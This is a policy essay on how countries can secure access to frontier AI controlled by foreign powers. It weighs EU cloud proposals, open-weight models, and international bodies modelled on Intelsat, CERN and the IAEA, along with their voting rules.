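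Most of the duties fall on businesses that use AI, because existing regulators already supervise them. Bans target uses of AI almost four times as often as they target a system's capabilities. A health ministry can therefore punish a hospital for using an unsafe model more easily than it can make the developer fix the model. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding rules for providers, but their markets are small enough for a foreign company to leave.

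The EU has more influence, though how much is uncertain. Schwab and colleagues summarise research arguing that companies can sell the same model everywhere and provide the extra paperwork only in Europe. Other researchers argue that the EU's code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, so companies would apply them worldwide rather than build a separate European model. If they are right, European rules also protect users elsewhere, such as a clinic in Peru.

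Domestic rules can reduce surveillance and shaping, for example by limiting how long a provider keeps patient data or requiring notice before it replaces a model. They do little to prevent denial of access and may make it more likely. AI researcher Daan Juijn, who co-wrote *Europe 2031*, told Science|Business that the EU's AI Act assumes American companies won't want to lose the European market. If computing power becomes scarce, they may prefer to sell it elsewhere.

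A government can also require power companies and hospitals to plan for losing access to an AI model, and limit what AI agents can do on their networks. Woodward and Rogoyski think that for a country with little money, a pound spent on basic cybersecurity almost certainly protects more today than a pound spent training a model, because attackers who use AI still mostly exploit old passwords and unpatched software.

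| Protection | Denial | Surveillance | Shaping | Head start | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-owned sovereign cloud | Little help | Some help, mainly for encrypted files | None | None | Usually higher fees |
| Open weights on national machines | Strong for the copy the country holds | Strong | Partial, through testing and retraining | Little help | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
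| Adapted national model | Strong if run at home | Strong if run at home | Good for local languages and facts | None | Under $10 million per model, plus computers |
| Allied frontier model | Strong for members, except for chips | Strong against outsiders | Strong for members | Strong if it keeps up | About $500 billion over four years |
| Access guarantee | Some, while Washington allows it | None | None | Some, if it covers new models | Political concessions, or land and power |
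| Rules at home | None, and suppliers may leave | Some | Some | None | Regulators' staff and some lost services |

### What the EU has adopted and what it has proposed

The EU's main plan to reduce its dependence is still a proposal. On 3 June 2026, the European Commission presented a technology sovereignty package that included the Cloud and AI Development Act. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains that the act addresses a shortage of data centres and reliance on a few foreign cloud companies. European providers' share of the European cloud market has fallen by about half from 29 per cent in 2017.

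The act aims to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years. This would cost €200 billion by 2036, and private investors would pay most of it. Juijn says American cloud companies spend that much on AI data centres in a single quarter. The act would also require governments to assess the risks of foreign control before buying cloud services for critical public work, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

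They would then choose among the four levels of protection described in Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*. Level one requires data centres in the EU, and level two requires proof of independence from other countries. Level three adds European ownership, control and staff. Level four requires control of the whole supply chain without foreign interference. An American company could easily meet level one, and that level would do little to protect against US surveillance or a cut-off. An AI service that runs on Nvidia chips would have trouble meeting level four.

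Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the EU's proposed act treats dependence as an information security problem and would probably preserve the status quo. Other critics, mostly from outside the EU, think it goes too far and call it discriminatory, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Lawmakers were still working on the proposal in November, Euronews reported in *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

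Another plan, InvestAI, aims to raise €200 billion and help build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Colossus 2, a single American site, has about 550,000. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States.

The EU and Canada signed a memorandum on AI cooperation in December 2025, and by October 2026 they were preparing a broader partnership. They could share computers, researchers and bargaining power, but neither has a frontier developer, so the pact can't give them a substitute for an American model. The EU's binding duties for developers of the most powerful models have applied since August 2025. The EU has therefore done more to regulate frontier AI than to secure its own continued access.

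### Europeans disagree about what to give up

*Europe 2031* makes the most alarming case for securing access. A group of AI researchers, investors and think-tank staff published the 18,000-word scenario on 11 June 2026, the day before the cut-off. In it, a fictional Commission official fails to persuade her superiors to take AI seriously. The United States rations Europe's computing power, American companies buy European car factories to make robots, and Europe loses jobs without gaining the tax revenue to support the people who lost them. By the end, the EU is close to breaking up.

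The scenario's best argument is that Europe can't wait for proof that frontier AI is essential. Data centres take years to build, and by the time Europe has proof, others may have already bought the chips and electricity. The authors don't want Europe to bet everything on its own frontier model, and Juijn says it should assume that it has lost that competition by default. They want Europe to invest in energy, chips and robotics, and to let American companies build data centres there in return for guaranteed access.

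Kaltheuner, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, replies that Europe could also make the opposite mistake, which the scenario leaves out, and commit itself to countering a danger that isn't real. That commitment would demand a lot of Europe. Kaltheuner notes that the scenario calls for weaker labour protections and for 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power to be in Europe by 2031. All countries outside the United States and China together now have less than a fifth of that power.

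Leicht agrees that losing access would be dangerous, but puts more weight on what Europe can offer. AI may design a medicine or a robot, but somebody still has to test and manufacture it, and Europeans, Japanese and South Koreans are good at that. If American AI companies depend on factories in these countries, Washington has a reason not to cut off the countries' access to AI. Leicht also wants governments to stop foreigners from buying the factories cheaply before the owners understand what they are worth.

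The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, thinks this would make Europe more dependent. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she argues that the side with better alternatives gets most of the profit. An AI model that runs a German factory would learn the factory's methods, prices and trade secrets. Once the factory had built its systems around that model, its owner couldn't easily switch to another, and the supplier could raise its prices. Europeans have already experienced this with app stores, where two companies set the terms for the makers of two million apps.

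Caffarra (2026) writes in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that Leicht expects American companies to keep their side of the bargain because they need Europe too. She objects that an industry's collective value to America doesn't help a manufacturer whose machines work with only one model. This is a serious weakness in Leicht's plan, but Caffarra also says open-weight models have narrowed the gap with American ones, which suggests a remedy. A manufacturer that keeps its own data and regularly tests a second model can use an American one and still be able to switch. Brookings similarly argues that countries in this position need portability, choice and bargaining power, and shouldn't try to make everything themselves.

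Caudron would have Europe give up the race for the most powerful model and compete on using AI well. He compares frontier models to a Ferrari in Paris, where cargo bikes, small electric cars and public transport are more useful. He argues that last year's model can do most of what governments and businesses need, and that building more data centres with American chips would only increase Europe's dependence. He is less convincing when he argues that no superpower could risk using AI for domination because it would bring down the world order. A limited cut-off, like the one in June, can hurt other countries without causing such a collapse.

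The American official Jacob Helberg rejects the goal of sovereignty altogether, dismissing it as backward. The best case for his position is that pursuing sovereignty would give European hospitals and manufacturers worse tools and make taxpayers pay to duplicate what American companies already sell. Those companies also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have good reason to keep serving Europe. This is a strong argument against buying inferior European products for everyday work, but a weaker one against paying for a fallback, because Washington overrode the companies' interests in June 2026.

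### How much is the newest model worth?

Much of this disagreement is factual and depends on how much more the newest model is worth than one some months older. If the difference is very small, Caudron is right and Europe can rely on open-weight models. If a short delay puts a country permanently behind, even $500 billion for a frontier model could be reasonable.

How much an older model matters depends on the task. The Nairobi bureau would hardly notice if its translation model were four months old, and most hospital letters don't need the newest model either. For industrial research, Leicht accepts that a few months' delay may matter little for now, since a factory might take 24 months to turn a discovery into a product.

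Cybersecurity is different because a lag of a few months can matter. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British tests in which the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model from eighteen months earlier. If the number of steps had grown by the same percentage each month, a model four months behind would have completed about two-thirds as many as the newest, and a model a year behind about 30 per cent. These are rough figures from one type of test. Checking logs or choosing which software to patch first often doesn't require the best model, but a bank has a serious problem if it can't find a flaw until four months after attackers do.

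Leicht worries more that small delays will add up. American developers use their best models to build the next ones, so he expects the gap of about four months between the frontier and its followers to grow. If automated factories also make it much faster to test and improve products, a company that always gets its model four months late could fall further behind each time. Nobody has yet shown this happening across an economy, and Kimi K3 is some evidence against a growing gap, since it brought open-weight models closer to the frontier in most areas other than hacking.

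For now, the evidence supports paying for early access where a delay is dangerous and accepting an older model for other uses. A European government could negotiate frontier access for its cybersecurity agency, banks and power grid, and run most public services on open-weight models. Peru's savings banks would also benefit from early access, but Peru has less to bargain with. It could join a regional group that shares computers and a security team, and ask the team to warn everyone in the group as soon as a partner with better access finds a flaw.

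## Is an international body the only steward everyone could accept?

A savings bank in Peru that waits for a better-connected neighbour to warn it about a flaw still depends on other people's goodwill. One response is that humanity should control frontier AI jointly, through a body that belongs to no single country. The argument has three steps:

1. No people will accept another's sole control of a technology that decides its security and prosperity.
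2. Every national government and every company is foreign to most of humanity.
3. Therefore, only a steward that everyone shares could be acceptable to everyone.

Every government and company is foreign to most people. About 4 per cent of people live in the United States and 17 per cent in China, so even a steward that those two countries ran together would be foreign to nearly four-fifths of the world.

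Whether people would accept only an international body is less clear, because they already put up with a good deal of foreign control. Phones everywhere use GPS, which the American military runs, and most Nigerians told Pew that they trusted both the United States and China to regulate AI. The claim is more plausible for an arrangement that nobody could leave, and for AI more decisive than today's. In June 2026, most users who lost access to a model could go back to the one they had used the week before. A country whose hospitals, factories and army all relied on one foreign system would have much more reason to object.

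The conclusion is the weakest step in the argument, because if no country's people would accept another country's sole control, it follows only that nobody should have sole control. Several rival stewards, or model weights that anyone can download, would also meet that condition. Some people might reject a shared steward too. If votes were allocated by population, Americans would have 4 per cent of the say over models that American companies built, and they could complain of foreign control just as Kenyans can now. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, the overall lean towards international rules came entirely from people outside the two AI powers.

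### Advising, inspecting and holding

An international body could do three different jobs. It could advise governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does by summarising research. It could inspect, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does when it checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Or it could act as a steward, holding models itself and deciding who uses them.

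| Job | Denial | Surveillance | Shaping | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | No protection | No protection | Can publicise known problems | Can tell everyone roughly what new models can do |
| Inspect | No protection, unless a treaty also forbids cut-offs | Can check what data companies keep | Can test for bias and hidden behaviour | Can learn of dangerous abilities early |
| Hold | Members decide together who gets access | Members need rules on who may read the logs | Members decide how to train the model | Members share new abilities and findings |

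The argument about sole control supports an international body only if that body holds frontier models itself. In December 2026, no international body held a frontier model or had a right to inspect one.

### What the United Nations has

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an advisory panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and an annual meeting of governments, companies and campaigners, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

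In its first report, the panel argues that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that the co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. That choice makes the panel easier for rival governments to accept, but leaves it with no influence over who gets a model.

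The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a week after Washington lifted its ban on foreigners using Anthropic's models. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers. In his opening speech, in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Secretary-General António Guterres said that most nations "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures".

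The meeting ended with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the view that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". The co-chairs called the UN a "distinctive convening platform", which is a much smaller role than steward. The next session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Tanner and colleagues point out that the General Assembly has so far authorised no others after it.

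### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has founded another body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that it operates outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing.

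The first countries to sign the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania. 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, that by November WAICO had 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

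Experts at a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments, and said it had no Western and few African participants. The remark about Africa seems unfair, since ten of the first 29 signatories were African. The doubt about commitments is better founded. China's foreign ministry says WAICO will focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South, and in November the ministry was still turning it into a working body. WAICO's stated aims don't include owning or inspecting AI models.

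Some countries see no need to choose between the two powers' projects. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

### What governments say they want

The United States rejects international control of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that at a Security Council debate in September 2025, American officials opposed every multilateral initiative on AI governance. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance". In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

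Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, was the American speaker in Geneva. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, she argued that companies understand the technology far better than governments do, and that only voluntary cooperation between the two is "agile enough" to keep AI secure. She offered to share American AI through agreements with individual countries. There is a reasonable case for her position, since UN negotiations take years while models change within months, and a world body would give hostile governments some influence over American companies. These are good reasons to worry about a UN body that runs models, but they hardly apply to a panel that summarises research.

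China told the meeting it had consistently supported the UN as "the primary channel" for governing AI. Its industry minister said all countries had an equal right to develop AI and benefit from it, and presented open-source models such as DeepSeek's as something all humanity could share. He offered training and cooperation on open models, but did not offer joint ownership of a model.

Roberto Viola of the European Commission, speaking for the EU, wanted international discussions to start from scientific evidence and offered the EU's experience with risk-based rules for others to draw on. India's junior foreign minister called the UN "the world's foremost platform for forging global consensus", but said the Global South needed more capacity to take part fully. The Dialogue had no decision-making power, although he described it as "a deciding forum".

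Speaking for the G77 and China, a group of more than 130 developing countries, Uruguay called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and asked for voluntary financing, technology transfer, and permanent help with skills and institutions. Indonesia's minister described the priority as "capacity before compliance". Zambia, speaking for a separate group of countries interested in training and infrastructure, urged states not to impose unilateral economic measures that breach international law, but didn't name the United States.

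None of these speakers asked for an international body to own a frontier model. The United Arab Emirates' AI minister came closest. He said that institutions like the UN could be "the custodians" of where AI takes humanity, and compared concentrated control of the technology to tyranny. Most governments seem to want computers, training and money first, and a jointly owned model would provide these only if its owners also agreed to pay for them.

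### Inspectors need permission

An inspector could do a lot for outsiders without owning any AI systems, but someone would have to give it access to them. It could check whether an American company deletes a Kenyan ministry's prompts as promised, or whether users in Manila get the same model as users in Boston.

The UK AI Security Institute is the most experienced foreign tester of American models, yet it lost early access to them for about two weeks in autumn 2026. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which draws on The Telegraph, attributes the restored access to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. President Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. If a close ally needs a minister to lobby for access, an international agency with Chinese and Iranian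 members would have much more trouble getting it.

Even testers with access usually can't act on what they find. Schwab and colleagues studied evaluation bodies in twenty jurisdictions and found that almost none had the power to do so.

The IAEA, which people often suggest as a model, has weaker inspection rights over nuclear powers than over other countries, and outsiders need the reverse for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of their nuclear material, while the five nuclear powers it recognises choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI body with equivalent rules would inspect Kenya and Brazil thoroughly, but the United States and China would decide which of their sites it could see. Inspectors would also find AI harder to track than uranium, because a company can copy a model's weights in hours and change the model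 overnight. Chips would be easier to count, since a data centre that draws more than 100 megawatts is difficult to hide.

### Intelsat and the American majority

The United States dominated satellite technology, but it built the first global system of communications satellites with its allies through a jointly owned organisation, Intelsat. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examine this precedent and ask whether a similar organisation could develop AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

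Intelsat began in 1964. Its members owned shares, contributed money in proportion to them and received revenue in the same proportion. An American company, Comsat, held the American share and managed the satellites. The members also committed to offering the service worldwide without discrimination, so a country could use the satellites without owning much of the system. For outsiders, this duty would be the most valuable part of an AI version of Intelsat, because it directly addresses the risk of being denied access.

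The United States started with 61 per cent of the votes, Western Europe with 30.5 per cent, and Canada, Australia and Japan with 8.5 per cent between them. New members could take up to 17 per cent in total, which would reduce every founder's share by the same proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6 per cent, so the other members could never outvote the United States. But important decisions needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 points, or 73.5 per cent at the start, so the United States also needed partners, such as Britain and France, which had 14.5 per cent together.

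Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, each member's share was based on how much it used the system, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board. As other countries used the satellites more, the American share fell to roughly a quarter by the 1980s.

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat served both the United States and its allies better than a purely American system would have. The allies got a share of a technology they couldn't yet build, and the United States got money, partners and a single network on terms it could accept. Intelsat shows that a leading power can find it worthwhile to share a technology.

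Washington had a stronger reason to share satellites than it has to share AI, though. A satellite link to Kenya needs a ground station there, but an American AI model can work without Kenya's help. Countries that supply chips or chipmaking machines have the most bargaining power, so an AI version of Intelsat would probably begin with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Not everyone accepted Intelsat, either. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971.

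### A laboratory like CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shares power more equally among its members. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and it now has 25 members. Richer countries pay more, but every member has one vote. Its founding convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results.

These rules suit physics better than frontier AI. A laboratory that published its weights would let everyone use them, including criminals, and could no longer control how they were used. If it kept them secret, its members would need to agree on who could use the model and for what, which CERN's members rarely need to do with a discovery about particles. Armies will also want the best AI, so a ban on military work would be harder to keep.

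Money is another difficulty. CERN spends roughly $1.5 billion a year, about what a single frontier training run may cost by late 2027. In a 2025 blueprint, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a "CERN for AI" would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. Leicht later estimated that a competitive frontier model would cost about ten times as much per year. If he is right, a laboratory with the smaller budget could do useful safety research, but its members would still depend on American or Chinese companies for the best models.

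Nor is CERN open to everyone in all circumstances. It ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

### Middle powers on their own

Since the US government rejects shared control, other countries could try to build a steward without it. Chatham House thinks global rules have no chance without the United States and its AI companies, but suggests using the UN's Dialogue as a basis for cooperation among middle powers. Leicht's ideal group of the EU, Japan and five other allies is the obvious candidate.

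About 770 million people, or 9 per cent of humanity, live in those countries. For everyone else, their joint model would be another foreign model. If votes were proportional to economic output, the EU would have close to 60 per cent of them, nearly the share the United States had in Intelsat. The Japanese might then doubt that they had gained much by depending on the EU instead of the United States.

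A Nairobi translation bureau or a Peruvian bank could still benefit, because a third supplier under different governments would make a cut-off less harmful. But this benefit comes from competition, so a single country that built a good model and sold it reliably would provide it just as well.

### A reserve for emergencies

A more modest design would not need permission from any frontier developer. The IAEA owns a reserve in Kazakhstan of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fuel a large power reactor. Member countries can buy from it if political events interrupt their normal supply.

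An international body could do the same with AI by storing the strongest open-weight models and keeping computers ready in several regions. The chips for a hundred installations of Kimi K3 would cost about $200–260 million, not counting buildings, electricity and staff. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that he would soon submit proposals for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Pakistan and Zimbabwe spoke in favour of the idea. Such a fund could also pay for the reserve.

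Unlike uranium, a model goes out of date quickly, so the body would have to replace its models often and hope that companies kept publishing new ones. It would also need to buy chips, and the US government has a good deal of control over those. Within those limits, the reserve could keep a hospital's records system running during a cut-off, but it would do nothing about the head start.

### Who could outvote whom

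Voting rules largely determine whether members share control in practice. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, requires 85 per cent of the votes for its most important decisions, so any member with more than 15 per cent can block one alone. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can block such a decision even if the other 190 members all support it. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have only about 14 per cent, not quite enough to block one.

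| Voting rule | American share | Can the United States block a decision alone? | Can the others decide without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF: 85% of votes | About 16.5% | Yes | No |
| Intelsat in 1964: 73.5% of votes | 61% | Yes | No |
| UN General Assembly: two-thirds of 193 states | One vote | No | Yes, with 129 votes |

This American veto delayed a plan to give developing countries a larger share of the IMF's votes. Members agreed to the plan in 2010, but it needed 85 per cent of the votes and took effect only in 2016, because the US Congress waited five years to approve it.

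Giving each state one vote creates the opposite problem. In the General Assembly, important decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, or 129 if every state votes. The 129 least populous states have less than a tenth of the world's people. The G77's members could also reach two-thirds alone. A Kenyan government might find that fair, but no American president would hand over a frontier model on those terms, and India would have little reason to accept the same vote as Tuvalu.

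A double majority could work better. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, uses one when its members can't agree. A decision then needs the support of 60 per cent of member countries and of donors who provide 60 per cent of the money, so neither donors nor recipients can decide alone. The drawback is that many proposals would fail.

What happens when a vote fails is just as important, because it determines whether a veto blocks access or protects it. Suppose the members of a shared AI body must decide whether hospitals in Iran may use its model. If granting access takes 85 per cent of the vote, the United States alone can keep the hospitals out. If the hospitals already have access and removing it takes 85 per cent, any group with more than 15 per cent can protect them.

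It would make sense to let a small number of members suspend a dangerous model for everyone but require a very large majority to cut off one country. Members who suspend a model for everyone lose it themselves, which gives them a reason not to do it lightly, but they lose nothing by voting to exclude another country.

### Problems that voting can't solve

Whatever the votes in an international body, the government hosting its computers could seize them or turn off the power. A body with all its machines in Texas would depend on the US government much as Anthropic does. Treaties can protect an organisation's buildings from its host's police, but only as long as the host obeys them.

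A single world steward would also be an obvious target for spies and for anyone planning a coup, and if it made a bad mistake in training, everyone would get the same faulty model. To address this, Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) proposes a network of laboratories in several countries that would share safety research but remain independent enough to check one another. To make theft and seizure harder, members could also store copies of the weights in different countries and divide the key so that unlocking a copy would take any five of seven governments. But a network of independent laboratories is partway to having several stewards, so this reply gives up part of the case for a single one.

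Great powers would probably dominate the body, as they do the IMF. For a Peruvian bank, a small say under published rules would still be better than none, especially if the rules included a duty to serve every member. A dominant member's share can fall over time, as it did at Intelsat, though it may not fall by much, as at the IMF.

Many people would object more strongly to sharing a frontier model with Russia, Belarus and Iran, all of which have signed the WAICO agreement. Interpol, the international police organisation, has had this problem for years, as some governments have used its wanted notices to pursue dissidents abroad. A shared AI body could reduce the danger by keeping the weights, giving members hosted access under common rules, and refusing to help with political policing. Autocracies can already download capable open-weight models, so the body would add less to their abilities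 than it might seem. But it could hardly exclude autocracies and still be a steward that everyone accepts, since about a sixth of humanity lives in China alone.

Governments and their citizens may also want different things. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting, and that governments were the only group to put training and infrastructure first. Most of the other groups put safety first. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes campaigners' request for bans on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring. Some governments at the same meeting would be reluctant to give up these practices.

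Other international bodies offer partial remedies. In the International Labour Organization, each country sends four delegates, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers, and each votes separately. The European Court of Human Rights lets people bring cases against their own governments. A journalist whose government had asked the shared body for her prompts would need a similar right. Autocracies would resist granting it, and they might also choose the delegates who were supposed to be independent. These remedies would therefore work best for people who already have some protection at home.

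### Doing without a single steward

Competition is the simplest alternative. If several companies under different governments sold models of similar quality, none of them would have sole control, and users could switch. In 2026, this was partly true for everyday work such as the Nairobi bureau's translations. Competition offers less protection against surveillance, and it may encourage developers to release models before testing them enough. It also fails when one country's model is far ahead.

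The United States and China could instead inspect each other. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. For thirteen years they checked what left the gates, and neither country had to give an international body control of anything. A similar agreement on AI might make a dangerous race less likely, which would benefit everyone, but it would mainly reassure Washington and Beijing about each other. Both could still cut off Kenya's access to AI, and they might even agree on what to withhold.

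Open weights do the most to remove a foreign controller. They already exist, and a government can use them without a treaty. But nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. If a future model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, most people would probably prefer even a foreign steward to none. Open weights are therefore a good option for models whose misuse defenders can handle, but a poor one for the most dangerous models, which people have the most reason to want under shared control.

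An international body would also have trouble sharing the head start. Suppose it had learned of the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026. Telling every member on the same day would have given Peru's banks the same warning as America's, but it would also have informed every member's intelligence service. A spy agency could begin using a weakness long before the banks finished replacing their encryption. The body could instead have advised members to upgrade and kept the details secret, but then it would have been asking Peru to trust its staff with knowledge that Peru didn't have, much as Washington does now.
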